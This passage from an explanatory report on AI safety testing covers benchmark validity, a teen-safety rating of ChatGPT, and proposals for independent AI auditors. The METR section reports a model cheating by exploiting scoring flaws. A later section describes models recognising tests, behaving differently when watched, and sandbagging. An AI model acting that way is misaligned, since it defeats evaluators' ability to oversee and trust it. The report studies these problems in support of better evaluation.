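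False alarms matter even more for an Excellent grade, which depends on the chatbot's score alone. With the judges in this example, a chatbot that never gave an unsafe answer would still score 2%, twenty times the limit for that grade. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the margin of error around a score can span several grades.

Luck matters most in the grades for individual hazards. A grade of Excellent for one hazard allows at most one unsafe answer in 1,000. Even if the judges made no mistakes, a chatbot that gives unsafe answers at three times that rate would have a one-in-five chance of being graded Excellent.

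The score also doesn't measure how useful the chatbot is, so a chatbot that refused every request would score very well. MLCommons discourages developers from tuning a system to refuse the tested topics and can ban those who break its rules. But a system can also score well by accident. In a pilot test with images, some models appeared safe only because they had misunderstood the request.

### What 445 benchmarks measure

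In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues reviewed the construct validity of 445 language model benchmarks. They started with 46,114 papers from leading conferences and used keywords, a language model and finally 29 expert reviewers to find those that introduced a benchmark.

About 78% of the papers defined what they were trying to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Benchmarks that test how well a model follows human values, for example, often try to measure "harmlessness", which has no agreed meaning. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12% relied entirely on data that was easy to get. Such data can miss a model's weaknesses. An exam that bans calculators uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model can do well on its questions and still fail with larger numbers.

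Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Without these, a reader can't tell whether the top-ranked model is better or just lucky. Comparing two cars after one crash each had the same problem. Some evidence of construct validity appeared in 53.4% of papers, but the standard was low enough to include cases where the designers merely suggested that their benchmark captured users' intentions better than others did. Only 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting.

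These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers read each of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The papers also date from 2024 or earlier, and most of the benchmarks measure ability rather than safety. Safety benchmarks may well do worse, because people usually agree more easily on whether a sum is correct than on whether an answer is harmful.

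### Interviews with benchmark developers

For *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five people who had built safety benchmarks on subjects such as mental health, bias and toxic language. Four worked in industry and one at a university. The researchers found them through their own contacts and social media, spoke to each for about an hour between November 2025 and January 2026, and looked for common themes in the transcripts.

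The developers hoped that people would use safety benchmarks to compare models and hold companies to account. But those in industry said their own safety evaluations did not rely on published benchmarks. They used records of real conversations, user feedback, and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. One developer had put a benchmark online and presented it at a conference, but didn't know whether anyone was using it.

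Only one of the five regularly updated his benchmark, and he estimated an expiry date for each set of prompts he published. He expected published prompts to end up in AI companies' training data almost immediately. The others had no plans to update theirs, partly because they had little reason to and partly because new data was expensive or hard to get.

They also differed on how to handle disagreement among human raters. The mental-health developer had held repeated training sessions and several rounds of labelling, because even psychiatrists struggled to agree on what was harmful. Another thought that a benchmark should record the range of opinion instead of forcing a single answer. Both views are reasonable, but a benchmark that discards disputed cases is more reliable and covers fewer of the situations where a chatbot is likely to respond badly.

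A sample of five volunteers from the researchers' own circles can't show how common any of this is. But it suggests that a poor benchmark might survive because a developer who never learns how products behave in use can't discover that the scores are wrong.

### A crash-test laboratory for chatbots

Common Sense Media, a US non-profit known for rating films and games for families, launched the Youth AI Safety Institute on 5 May 2026 (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute*). The institute models itself on crash testing and hopes that public ratings will push companies to compete on safety. Its starting budget is $20 million a year (Duffy, *Child safety lab launching ‘independent crash testing’ for AI tools*). According to Common Sense Media, the money comes from the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic, Pinterest, the Walton Family Foundation, the banker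 Gene Sykes and other donors, none of whom has a say in the institute's research.

Researchers at the Youth AI Safety Institute pose as teenagers, using ordinary accounts with the product's protections switched on. This is slower than sending prompts straight to the underlying model, but it tests what a teenager would use, including filters, parental controls and pop-ups. According to the institute's *How we conduct AI risk assessments*, researchers rate each harm by how bad it would be and how likely it is. An unlikely severe harm is rated High risk, and a severe harm that happens even infrequently is rated Unacceptable. The overall rating is a judgement by researchers and advisers, not an average.

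On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of restrictions and features for accounts it believes belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. The Youth AI Safety Institute had been testing ChatGPT with teenage accounts since July, and it repeated the same tests after the launch. Before testing the new mode, it published a list of questions in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*. This is a step towards registering a trial in advance, though a list of questions leaves researchers more freedom than a registered primary outcome.

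In October, after testing ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts, the Youth AI Safety Institute rated it an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. The rating partly reflects how ChatGPT responded to signs of a mental-health crisis. Three psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of 390 mental-health prompts called for referral to a professional or another source of help. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) gives these results for the 201 prompts.

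| The answer included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific kind of health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Any of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Advice to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The institute requires 95% for clear crisis disclosures, and ChatGPT missed this threshold on three of the five kinds of severe harm. With 201 prompts, the margin of error around 74% is about six points in either direction, far too small to explain the shortfall. But the drop from 77% to 74% could easily be due to chance. The drop in hotline referrals is harder to attribute to chance, although the institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the new mode may not be responsible.

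The result also depends on the decision not to count advice to tell a trusted adult as a referral. If it had counted, at least 94% of answers would have been adequate, very close to the threshold. The psychiatrists may be right that a teenager in crisis needs more than that advice, but the institute did not calculate how closely its raters agreed.

A chatbot could pass this test by adding a hotline number to every answer. ChatGPT already gave a crisis resource in response to 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), none of which called for one. The institute sensibly considers a missed crisis much worse than an unnecessary referral. It also notes that teenagers may stop reading referrals if they see too many, so a product could raise its score while becoming less helpful in a crisis.

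ChatGPT did better at refusing directly harmful requests. It generally refused to give methods of self-harm or plans for extreme dieting, and it consistently refused explicit sexual roleplay. A parent who reads the rating "unacceptable risk" might not expect these refusals.

### OpenAI's response

OpenAI disputes Common Sense's methods and some of its findings, according to *ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says* (Fried, 2026). Testers linked more than a dozen new teenage accounts to parent accounts and discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for five minutes to an hour, but no parent received an alert. OpenAI replied that much of this testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours.

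The institute found that some accounts had been linked for less than the roughly three hours OpenAI says are necessary and others for longer, but it didn't say how many of each. If only six had been linked long enough, their six failures would still be compatible with a system that sends an alert up to 39% of the time. Even a 39% rate would be poor for such explicit messages. Parents would also have had no way of knowing about the delay, because OpenAI added it to its help page only after reviewing the draft assessment. Linking a few dozen accounts, waiting a day and repeating the conversations would show whether the delay explains the failures.

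OpenAI has a better case on its age-prediction system. Testers who had registered as 19-year-olds said they were 13 and discussed middle school, but the system did not move them into the teenage mode. The testing lasted seven days, while OpenAI says a prediction can take up to two weeks and that users get weaker protections in the meantime. Two weeks may be too long, but the test was too short to show that the system doesn't work.

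OpenAI also says its own, much larger data show that under-18s saw more hotline information during the period. This is compatible with the institute's result, because the total could rise if more teenagers were in distress or if ChatGPT gave the information to people who didn't need it. To answer the criticism, OpenAI would have to show how often ChatGPT gave hotline information when a teenager did need it.

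Bruce Reed, who led the institute at its launch, told Hendrix that setting standards would be much harder than testing products against them. *Our first priorities* (Fowler, 2026) reports that the institute was still working on a first draft of those standards in the summer. Testing isn't easy either. Torney, the institute's head of AI assessments, writes in *Making AI safety evaluations smarter* that nobody in the field has settled how well a researcher can stand in for a real teenager, or whether raters' idea of harm matches what harms children. A full assessment can take weeks, and by then the product may have changed.

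### Grades for safety documents

Other raters assess companies' safety plans instead of testing their products. After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve companies published frontier safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage catastrophic risks from their most advanced models. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded these documents for the non-profit SaferAI in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, that cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible.

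Anthropic got the highest score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve documents on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could improve a lot by copying their competitors. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was zero.

These grades are based on what companies promise in writing, as if cars' crash ratings were based on their makers' design manuals. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that companies may not do what their documents describe, and that the grades reflect whether a commitment is present rather than how good it is. A careful company with a short document could therefore score lower than a careless company with a better-written one.

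The grades are still useful because they partly measure whether outsiders could tell if a company broke its promises. Many of the documents use phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. A company can't break a promise that it "may consider" pausing, but if it promises to pause when a model passes a stated test, outsiders can later find out whether it did.

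The law may discourage specific promises. In California, large developers of frontier models must publish a framework and can be fined up to $1 million each time they violate it. A specific promise is easier to violate than a vague one, so a company that wants to avoid fines has a reason to write a vague framework, which Stelling and colleagues would rate lower.

### The three ratings against the criteria

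The table applies the criteria for a good safety metric to all three.

| Criterion | AILuminate | ChatGPT for Teens rating | SaferAI's framework grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined construct | 12 hazards with written definitions | Eight principles and five severe harms | 65 kinds of written commitment |
| Prediction and threshold fixed beforehand | Grade boundaries, but no prediction about harm | 95% for crisis referrals, judgement for the overall rating | Scoring scale, but no prediction about harm |
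| Conditions of use | Single messages in US English, no expert attackers | Test accounts in the San Francisco area, mostly default settings | None, because the grades cover documents |
| Known measurement error | Partly, for the judges | Agreement between raters not calculated | Subjective scores, with published reasons |
| Access for replication | Practice prompts only | Anyone can open accounts, but the product changes | Anyone can read the documents |
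| Rule for withdrawal | Old versions become obsolete | Thresholds can change as evidence improves | No prediction whose failure could trigger it |
| Demonstrated link to harm | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet |
| Resistance to optimisation | Secret prompts and judges, bans for gaming | Weak for referrals, which a chatbot can add to every answer | Weak, because a company can rewrite its document |

SaferAI's grades are the easiest to check, but they measure harm least directly. AILuminate is the hardest to game, though outsiders can't repeat the official test. The ChatGPT rating is closest to what a user would experience and depends most on the raters' judgement.

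None of the three includes a prediction about real-world harm, but their publishers could add one. MLCommons could predict that, in a random sample of real conversations, chatbots rated Very Good will give fewer unsafe answers than those rated Fair. Companies have records of their chatbots' conversations, and some already use them for internal safety checks. With access to those records and protection for users' privacy, an outside laboratory could test the prediction, as Kahane did for cars.

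### A trial with a laboratory endpoint

Language models answer difficult questions about laboratory work well, which has led to fears that they could help untrained people make dangerous viruses. But a model's score on a biology benchmark is only a surrogate for what an untrained person could do in a laboratory with the model's help.

In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported a randomised trial that measured something much closer to the real outcome. In it, 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks, either with language models or with the internet alone. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%).

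The models clearly didn't turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. But with so few successes, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points in favour of the internet group to about 6 in favour of the language-model group. The models could have nearly doubled the success rate, and the trial might easily have missed it. Researchers would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. Hong and colleagues also combined the results of the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.7 to 2.6.

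The trial used models from mid-2025, and newer ones are considerably more capable, so it can't show that current models are safe. But its results do mean that a high benchmark score doesn't guarantee a large effect in the laboratory. To find out how well the benchmarks work as surrogates, researchers would have to repeat the trial with several generations of models and plot the laboratory benefit against the scores. Even completing the core sequence is only a surrogate for the ability to cause an outbreak, which nobody can ethically test.

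### How to score cheating

Even when testers agree on what to measure, they need a rule for awkward cases. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model cheated, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the task.

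Cheating by a model on a test resembles what drug researchers call an intercurrent event, such as a patient stopping treatment. Counting cheating as failure gives the lowest estimate of the model's ability, and counting it as success gives the highest. A company that wants to know how much work it can safely hand over to the model should probably count it as failure. The choice is harder for a regulator worried about dangerous abilities, because a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to do the task properly. Counting that attempt as failure could understate the model's ability, but counting it as success would credit the model with work it never did.

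The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, so people can choose whichever suits their argument. Publishing all the estimates is better than publishing one, and registering the main rule before testing would be better still. The two higher figures are also extrapolations, because METR has few tasks that take a person more than a couple of working days.

### When a model recognises a test

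Evaluators worry that models increasingly detect tests and behave differently during them, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam warned in an open statement that testers are losing the ability to see how models behave when the models believe nobody is watching.

Volkswagen's defeat device is a natural comparison because repeating the same test won't reveal the problem in either case. Some of the remedies are also similar, such as varying the test and checking what happens in real use.

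The comparison with Volkswagen fails because its engineers built the device deliberately, while a model may learn to recognise tests during training without anyone at the company intending it. Regulators could eventually make the engineers explain the device, but nobody can read a model's internal workings as an engineer reads a program. The car's software also relied on a few known signals, whereas a model might respond to clues as varied as an implausible story or an unusually tidy set of files, so testers can't be sure they have removed them all.

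A car rigged to cheat an emissions test on rollers will only look cleaner than it is. An AI model might hide harmful behaviour in one test and deliberately underperform in another to seem less capable, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers therefore can't assume that the error is always in the same direction.

A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily have a hidden plan. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR there is fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks to serve any very long-term goal. He also said it is very difficult to learn much from a test about how a model behaves in other settings.

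### Whether AI lacks the theory behind crash tests

Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Benchmarks* that this difficulty is a reason not to regulate AI by benchmark at all. They say a safety test is useful only if regulators can infer from the cases they tested what will happen in cases they didn't, which requires a theory of cause and effect. Their example is Newton's second law, F = ma. A car that withstands a crash at 50 km/h will withstand one at any lower speed, because a smaller deceleration means a smaller force. In medicine, researchers use theories about how a drug works in the body to decide which patients to include in a trial.

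A modern AI model has no such theory behind it. It learns statistical patterns by adjusting billions of numbers, and nobody knows which features of a prompt determine its answer. Stanovsky and colleagues imagine a regulator testing a talking toy with a list of safe and dangerous requests. By coincidence, every dangerous request on the list contains the word "help". A toy that refuses requests containing that word would pass, but it would tell a child how to build a bomb if the child asked without using the word. Regulators can't tell which shortcut a model has learned, so even with a long list they can't choose cases that would expose it.

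They conclude that a person should approve every decision by such a model in high-risk uses. In low-risk uses, they say, companies should define how the product can fail and warn users that these failures can't be fully prevented. They concede that drugs have unexplained side effects and that regulation needs only the best available theory, not a perfect one.

The history of crash testing doesn't support such a sharp contrast. Newton's law gives the force on the car, but injuries also depend on the belts, the air bags, the car's structure and the person inside. Critics of the frontal test suspect that designing cars for violent crashes has made them less safe in milder ones. In tests at the same speed, the Toyota RAV4 did well on one side and badly on the other. People came to trust crash ratings largely because researchers compared them with deaths and injuries on the road.

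Medicine relies on theory even less. Randomised trials can show whether a drug works without showing why. Doctors gave patients aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and the heartbeat drugs killed people even though the theory behind them was convincing.

Random sampling can provide some of the assurance that Stanovsky and colleagues seek from theory. The toy in their example passes because someone wrote the list of test requests by hand. If testers instead drew requests at random from what children actually say to the toy, the sample would include dangerous requests without the word "help" roughly as often as children make them. If the toy then passed every test, the rule of three would give an upper bound on its likely failure rate in that kind of use, whatever shortcut it had learned.

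Sampling can't replace theory when the use changes. For example, a toy tested on eight-year-olds may fail with teenagers. Random samples also protect poorly against people who search for failures on purpose. Unlike a car in a crash test, an AI system can face an attacker who tries thousands of prompts and needs only one that works, and records of past conversations may contain no example of that prompt. The case for human approval is therefore stronger for high-risk uses than for a toy, but a tired or hurried supervisor can also miss a rare mistake. Regulators who rely on human approval would need to test the supervisors too, for instance by slipping known errors into their work and counting how many they catch.

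## Proposals for independent AI testing bodies

A car rater can buy a car from a dealer and crash it without the maker's help. An AI tester can sign up as an ordinary user and send prompts, but can't get unreleased models or training records that way. Most proposals for independent AI testers therefore borrow from finance, where outsiders routinely inspect confidential accounts. The proposals differ most on whether the AI company chooses its own tester.

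### Audits with four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to examine AI companies much as accountants examine company accounts. The auditors would look at four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to chatbots.

People reading an audit also need to know how thorough it was, so the proposal grades audits by AI Assurance Level (AAL). In an AAL-1 audit, the auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess a particular system. Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it for frontier developers generally. In an AAL-2 audit, which they want the most advanced developers to have soon, auditors see more confidential information and assess the company more broadly. An AAL-4 audit would rule out any significant deception by the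 company, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

A stated level would have helped in the PIP case, where surgeons who relied on TÜV Rheinland's certificate couldn't tell that its auditors had never tested an implant. But people could mistake the level for a safety grade. It describes how thorough the audit was, so a company could truthfully advertise an AAL-2 audit whatever the auditors found. And until AAL-4 becomes feasible, even the best audit could miss a fraud like Volkswagen's.

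Audit conclusions would lapse automatically when the facts behind them changed. Auditors would occasionally do in-depth reviews of things that change slowly, such as how a company makes decisions, with extra reviews after a major release or a serious incident. Software would continuously check whatever changes from day to day.

Brundage and colleagues propose supervising AI auditors through a body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit that inspects the firms auditing US listed companies. The new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve the body's standards. But listed companies still choose and pay their own auditors, so a similar body for AI would add supervision without removing the client relationship that distorted Gujarat's audits. They also propose standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for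 a favourable auditor, and call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. The proposal's many contributors include staff of METR, UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company, who know the work well but whose employers could gain from more auditing.

### Licensed verifiers

In 2023 Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. A government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government could revoke a regulator's licence if its clients missed the targets.

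Fathom, a US non-profit, promotes a related idea, the independent verification organisation (IVO). An IVO is a licensed body of experts that checks whether an AI system meets stated criteria. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) report in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that 67% of Americans surveyed by Fathom had a positive impression of IVOs, though Fathom was asking about an idea it promotes.

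Kalkar and colleagues try to work out the details that most bills leave open. An IVO would test a particular version of a system in a particular use, and its finding would not apply to other versions, workflows or groups of users. The same model might need an IVO's evaluation when an employer uses it to screen job applicants, but not when someone uses it to draft emails. Before testing, the IVO would record its question, its methods and the evidence it needs, much as medical researchers register a trial. It would then report its findings and leave regulators, courts, insurers and buyers to decide how to respond.

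The paper also criticises most American laws and bills for concentrating on catastrophic risks at a few leading developers. Schools, hospitals and employers need evidence about how AI works in their own settings, which a test of the underlying model can't provide. That is a good reason to fund tests in those settings as well as tests of the models themselves. Model tests are still needed because a developer's most dangerous model may be one it hasn't released to these users. Two of the paper's four authors run an initiative that tests AI in everyday use, so they have a professional interest in widening the remit beyond catastrophic risks.

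### A fund that hires the tester

Kalkar and colleagues want the law to make AI companies pay into a common fund. The fund's administrator would invite IVOs to bid for each evaluation. Neither the companies nor the IVOs would sit on the administrator's governing body. The administrator would reject bids that fell short on expertise or security before comparing prices. A company could object that an IVO had a conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but could not choose its own evaluator. IVOs would receive their fees at agreed milestones, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more faults.

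The fund would keep a reserve for repeating tests and investigating incidents, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto that work. This resembles Gujarat's back-checks. But Gujarat paid auditors a flat fee, so none could win work by charging less. Kalkar and colleagues would keep some price competition, which would save money but give bidders a reason to plan as little testing as the committee will accept.

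The proposals cite several precedents for charging companies, though most are only partial. Listed companies pay fees to the PCAOB, but these fund its supervision of auditors, not the audits themselves. Drug companies pay the FDA to review trials that the companies ran. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board that hears appeals against its moderation decisions. The trust holds the board members' contracts, but the board still depends on Meta to replenish it. Gujarat's central fund is a closer match because it paid for the audits themselves.

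Koivula and Tlaie also propose pooled funding, following the example of the early TÜV associations. An association's engineer inspected its members' boilers, instead of each owner hiring an inspector. But the owners ran the associations, so they still governed their own inspectors. Keeping AI companies off the fund's governing body would avoid this problem but would require a law to make them pay.

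### An industry authority based on FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes rules for US brokerage firms, inspects them and can fine or expel them. In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering a similar body to vet AI models, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The plan stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed it.

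Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then began preparing a body of their own. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) adds that the companies hoped to launch the body by early 2027, without government oversight. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

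*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese summary of that report, has the fullest list of the authority's planned functions. The authority would support outside testing before a model's release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, certify auditors, and define how companies should carry out their existing safety promises. The working group had not decided whether the authority should run tests itself or leave them to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that some members think has too few resources. The first round of assessments would probably not cover Meta and many developers of open models.

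Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that nobody has set out the authority's enforcement powers. FINRA can enforce its rules because the law requires brokers who deal with the public to join and a government commission oversees those rules, but a member of the AI authority could leave. The founders would also help decide which rivals' models need testing, and some people in the industry fear that this would shut out competitors, especially makers of open models. Common rules for reporting incidents could still be valuable, because outsiders can't compare companies that count incidents differently.

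### Government testing institutes

CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute test some models before release, by agreement with the developers. Taxpayers fund both, so neither loses a client by reporting a bad result. They can also use classified information about weapons, which private testers would struggle to get. But neither can block a release, and a company that dislikes its treatment can stop cooperating. Stein and colleagues advise involving public bodies in the most sensitive tests, which is easiest where the law guarantees access, as it does for the FDA.

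### Law, pledge and plan

Of the American laws that Kalkar and colleagues list, only Illinois's requires an AI developer to have an outside audit. The table separates laws enacted by early December 2026 from company promises and government proposals.

| Measure | Status | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, July 2026 | Large frontier developers need a yearly outside audit of catastrophic risks from 2028 |
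| California SB 813 | Law, September 2026 | The state can recognise IVOs, but no developer has to use one |
| California AB 1405 | Law, September 2026 | AI auditors must register with the state by 2029 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law, May 2026 | Up to five IVOs take part in a pilot, and companies they verify can use this as evidence in civil cases |
| White House accord | Voluntary pledge, September 2026 | Each signatory hires an external auditor |
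| FRONTIER AI Act | Federal bill, July 2026 | Licensed IVOs would assess large frontier developers every six months |
| California experts' recommendations | Proposal, 18 November 2026 | Independent testing would become compulsory |
| Australian AI Standards | Announced plan, 10 November 2026 | Frontier developers would have to allow independent evaluation |

Illinois requires auditors to be competent and financially independent of the developers, but the law names no authority to approve them. California has created a system for recognising verifiers but does not require anyone to hire them. The proposals of 18 November would fill that gap. According to Random Lengths News, the state would set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Hadfield was one of the four experts who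 advised on the proposals.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them under standardised protocols (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026, *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*). A 2025 code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, also calls for independent external evaluators. Developers are exempt if their model is similar to one that is already acceptably safe, or if they have searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. A shortage of evaluators could therefore excuse a company from outside testing.

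Australia's plan has no draft legislation yet. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the government wants a new regulator and "significant penalties" but has not said which models the rules would cover or when they would start.

Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the White House accord is voluntary. It calls for technical controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive reports from both the internal and external reviewers. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method.

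According to CNA (2026), officials and the six signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) set a schedule on 3 December. Each company is to form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same day. The companies will therefore choose their auditors up to a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. Auditors can do useful work before then, but the first board review may have little independent evidence to consider.

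A federal discussion draft from June, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would protect licensed IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. That might attract firms that worry about being blamed for a disaster. It would also give them less reason to be careful, since people harmed by a negligent audit could not sue the auditor. Under such a rule, the finding of negligence against TÜV Rheinland would not have made it liable.

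### The designs compared

For the Standards Authority, the table reflects what was public in late September 2026.

| Design | Who pays | Who picks the tester | Access | Publication | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI audits (Brundage and colleagues) | Company, until someone finds a better way | Company, under standard terms | Deep, and greater at higher levels | Summary for the public, full report for the board and sometimes regulators | Customers, insurers and regulators can react |
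| IVOs with a common fund (Kalkar and colleagues) | Companies, through compulsory fees | Fund administrator | Whatever the test needs, with binding arbitration | Public statement of every result, full report for the oversight body | Regulators and courts decide |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Probably its members | Undecided, but it would certify auditors | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
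| Government institutes in the US and Britain | Taxpayers | Institute's own staff do the tests | By agreement with the company | Partly by agreement | No power to stop a release |
| White House accord | Company | Company | Not specified | Reports go to a board committee | The committee is to see that the company fixes problems |

In most of these designs, a bad result has no automatic consequence. Kalkar and colleagues separate testing from punishment so that an evaluator doesn't also act as judge. The separation works only if a regulator has the power to act. They report that a draft bill Anthropic has pitched in Congress would let the government intervene only over an "imminent catastrophic risk", such as a cyberattack or biological weapon that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. If an honest audit found a serious but smaller danger, publicity and customers would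 have to change the company's behaviour. In Gujarat, honest audits achieved little where the regulator was unlikely to act.

### Will competing auditors cut corners?

Scholl, whom Kalkar and colleagues cite, objects to a market in verification by pointing to how banks shopped for credit ratings before 2008. AI companies have a similar reason to reward speed and low cost. A developer with a finished model loses sales every week it waits, so it may prefer the auditor who finishes first and asks for the fewest documents, and a careful auditor would then lose business even if no one offered a bribe.

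Supporters of licensed markets reply that a government would decide who may compete. In Hadfield and Clark's design, private regulators can save money only in ways that still meet the government's targets. Under Ohio's proposal, the state could revoke an independent verification organisation's licence if the organisation lost its independence or its methods became obsolete. Competition might also produce better tests, because a single official tester has less reason to replace a method that no longer works.

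This reply is convincing where harm is common, because a government can compare accident rates among different verifiers' clients. It would have almost no catastrophes to compare. Suppose the clients of a careful verifier have a combined 0.1% chance of a disaster each year, and the clients of a lenient one have a combined 1% chance. The lenient verifier would still have about a 90% chance of a clean record after ten years.

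A government that licenses verifiers for rare risks therefore has to inspect their work directly. Kalkar and colleagues propose reviewing a random selection of evaluations, along with the most consequential ones and any that prompt credible complaints. If a conclusion lacked support, the verifier would have to reanalyse or retest at its own expense. A verifier with repeated serious failures would get no new work and could lose its licence. The review is most convincing if it includes fresh tests, because a verifier's paperwork can look in order even when it never made the measurements, as happened in Gujarat.

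Assigning the verifier would stop a company from choosing a lenient one, but the verifier would still be under pressure to work quickly. Kalkar and colleagues note that leading AI companies release a model about every two months. Their own procedure could easily take longer than that, because it includes a written plan, competing bids, possible arbitration over access, the tests, the company's response and retesting. At that release rate, a developer audited yearly would release about six models between audits. A yearly audit can cover a company's decision-making reasonably well, but the models need the extra reviews after major releases that Brundage and colleagues recommend.

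### Access and the right to publish

According to Kalkar and colleagues, developers have limited what outside evaluators could see and given them very little time. In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations, published AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Dave and colleagues say the conditions cover access to the model, pay that depends on the result, and when an evaluator with a conflict of interest should step aside. Evaluators can refuse work that doesn't meet the conditions, but they can't make a company accept the conditions.

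METR refuses payment from AI companies for its evaluations, so fees give it no reason to be lenient, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. It still needs an invitation to test an unreleased model, and a company could respond to an unwelcome report by not inviting it again. Auditors that refuse payment also need donors, and a whole industry of them is unlikely to find enough.

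In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies with "employee-like" privileges. Anthropic then partnered with Accenture, a large consulting firm, to provide the service. Accenture also helps businesses adopt Anthropic's models, so a harsh finding could hurt that business. US law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, and Kalkar and colleagues want a similar rule for IVOs.

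Embedded evaluators who work for another firm should find it easier to report bad news than Boeing's authorised representatives did, if they are allowed to publish it. Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes over publication have already begun. They also find Anthropic's offer of "enough access to meaningfully evaluate risks" too vague, because it leaves open who decides how much access is enough.

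Under one proposal, an independent verification organisation (IVO) would request the data it needs from a company, and an oversight body would check that the request was proportionate. The company could offer other data instead, as online platforms can when researchers request information under EU law. If the company and the IVO still disagreed, an arbitrator would make a binding decision. IVOs could examine trade secrets in secure environments that restrict copying, and an IVO that mishandled them could lose its licence.

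If a company still didn't provide the evidence, the IVO could publish a finding of insufficient evidence. Otherwise the company could withhold its worst records and pass based on the rest. But a buyer may not know whether the company hid information or the information never existed, so the IVO would also have to explain what was missing and how that limited its conclusions.

Evaluators can also lack access to information because it belongs to a supplier. Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside developer for data about an automated system. When the state's auditor asked for data, the agency failed to provide credible and complete records in time, which delayed later audits. Kalkar and colleagues therefore propose requiring developers to share information with anyone officially evaluating a product built on their models.

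The full report would go to the company and the oversight body, and also to a regulator or court if the company had to correct something. Everyone else would get a statement of what the IVO tested, the overall result and its limits. This would give companies less control than the White House accord does, because the accord's auditors report to a committee of the company's own board.

### Too few evaluators

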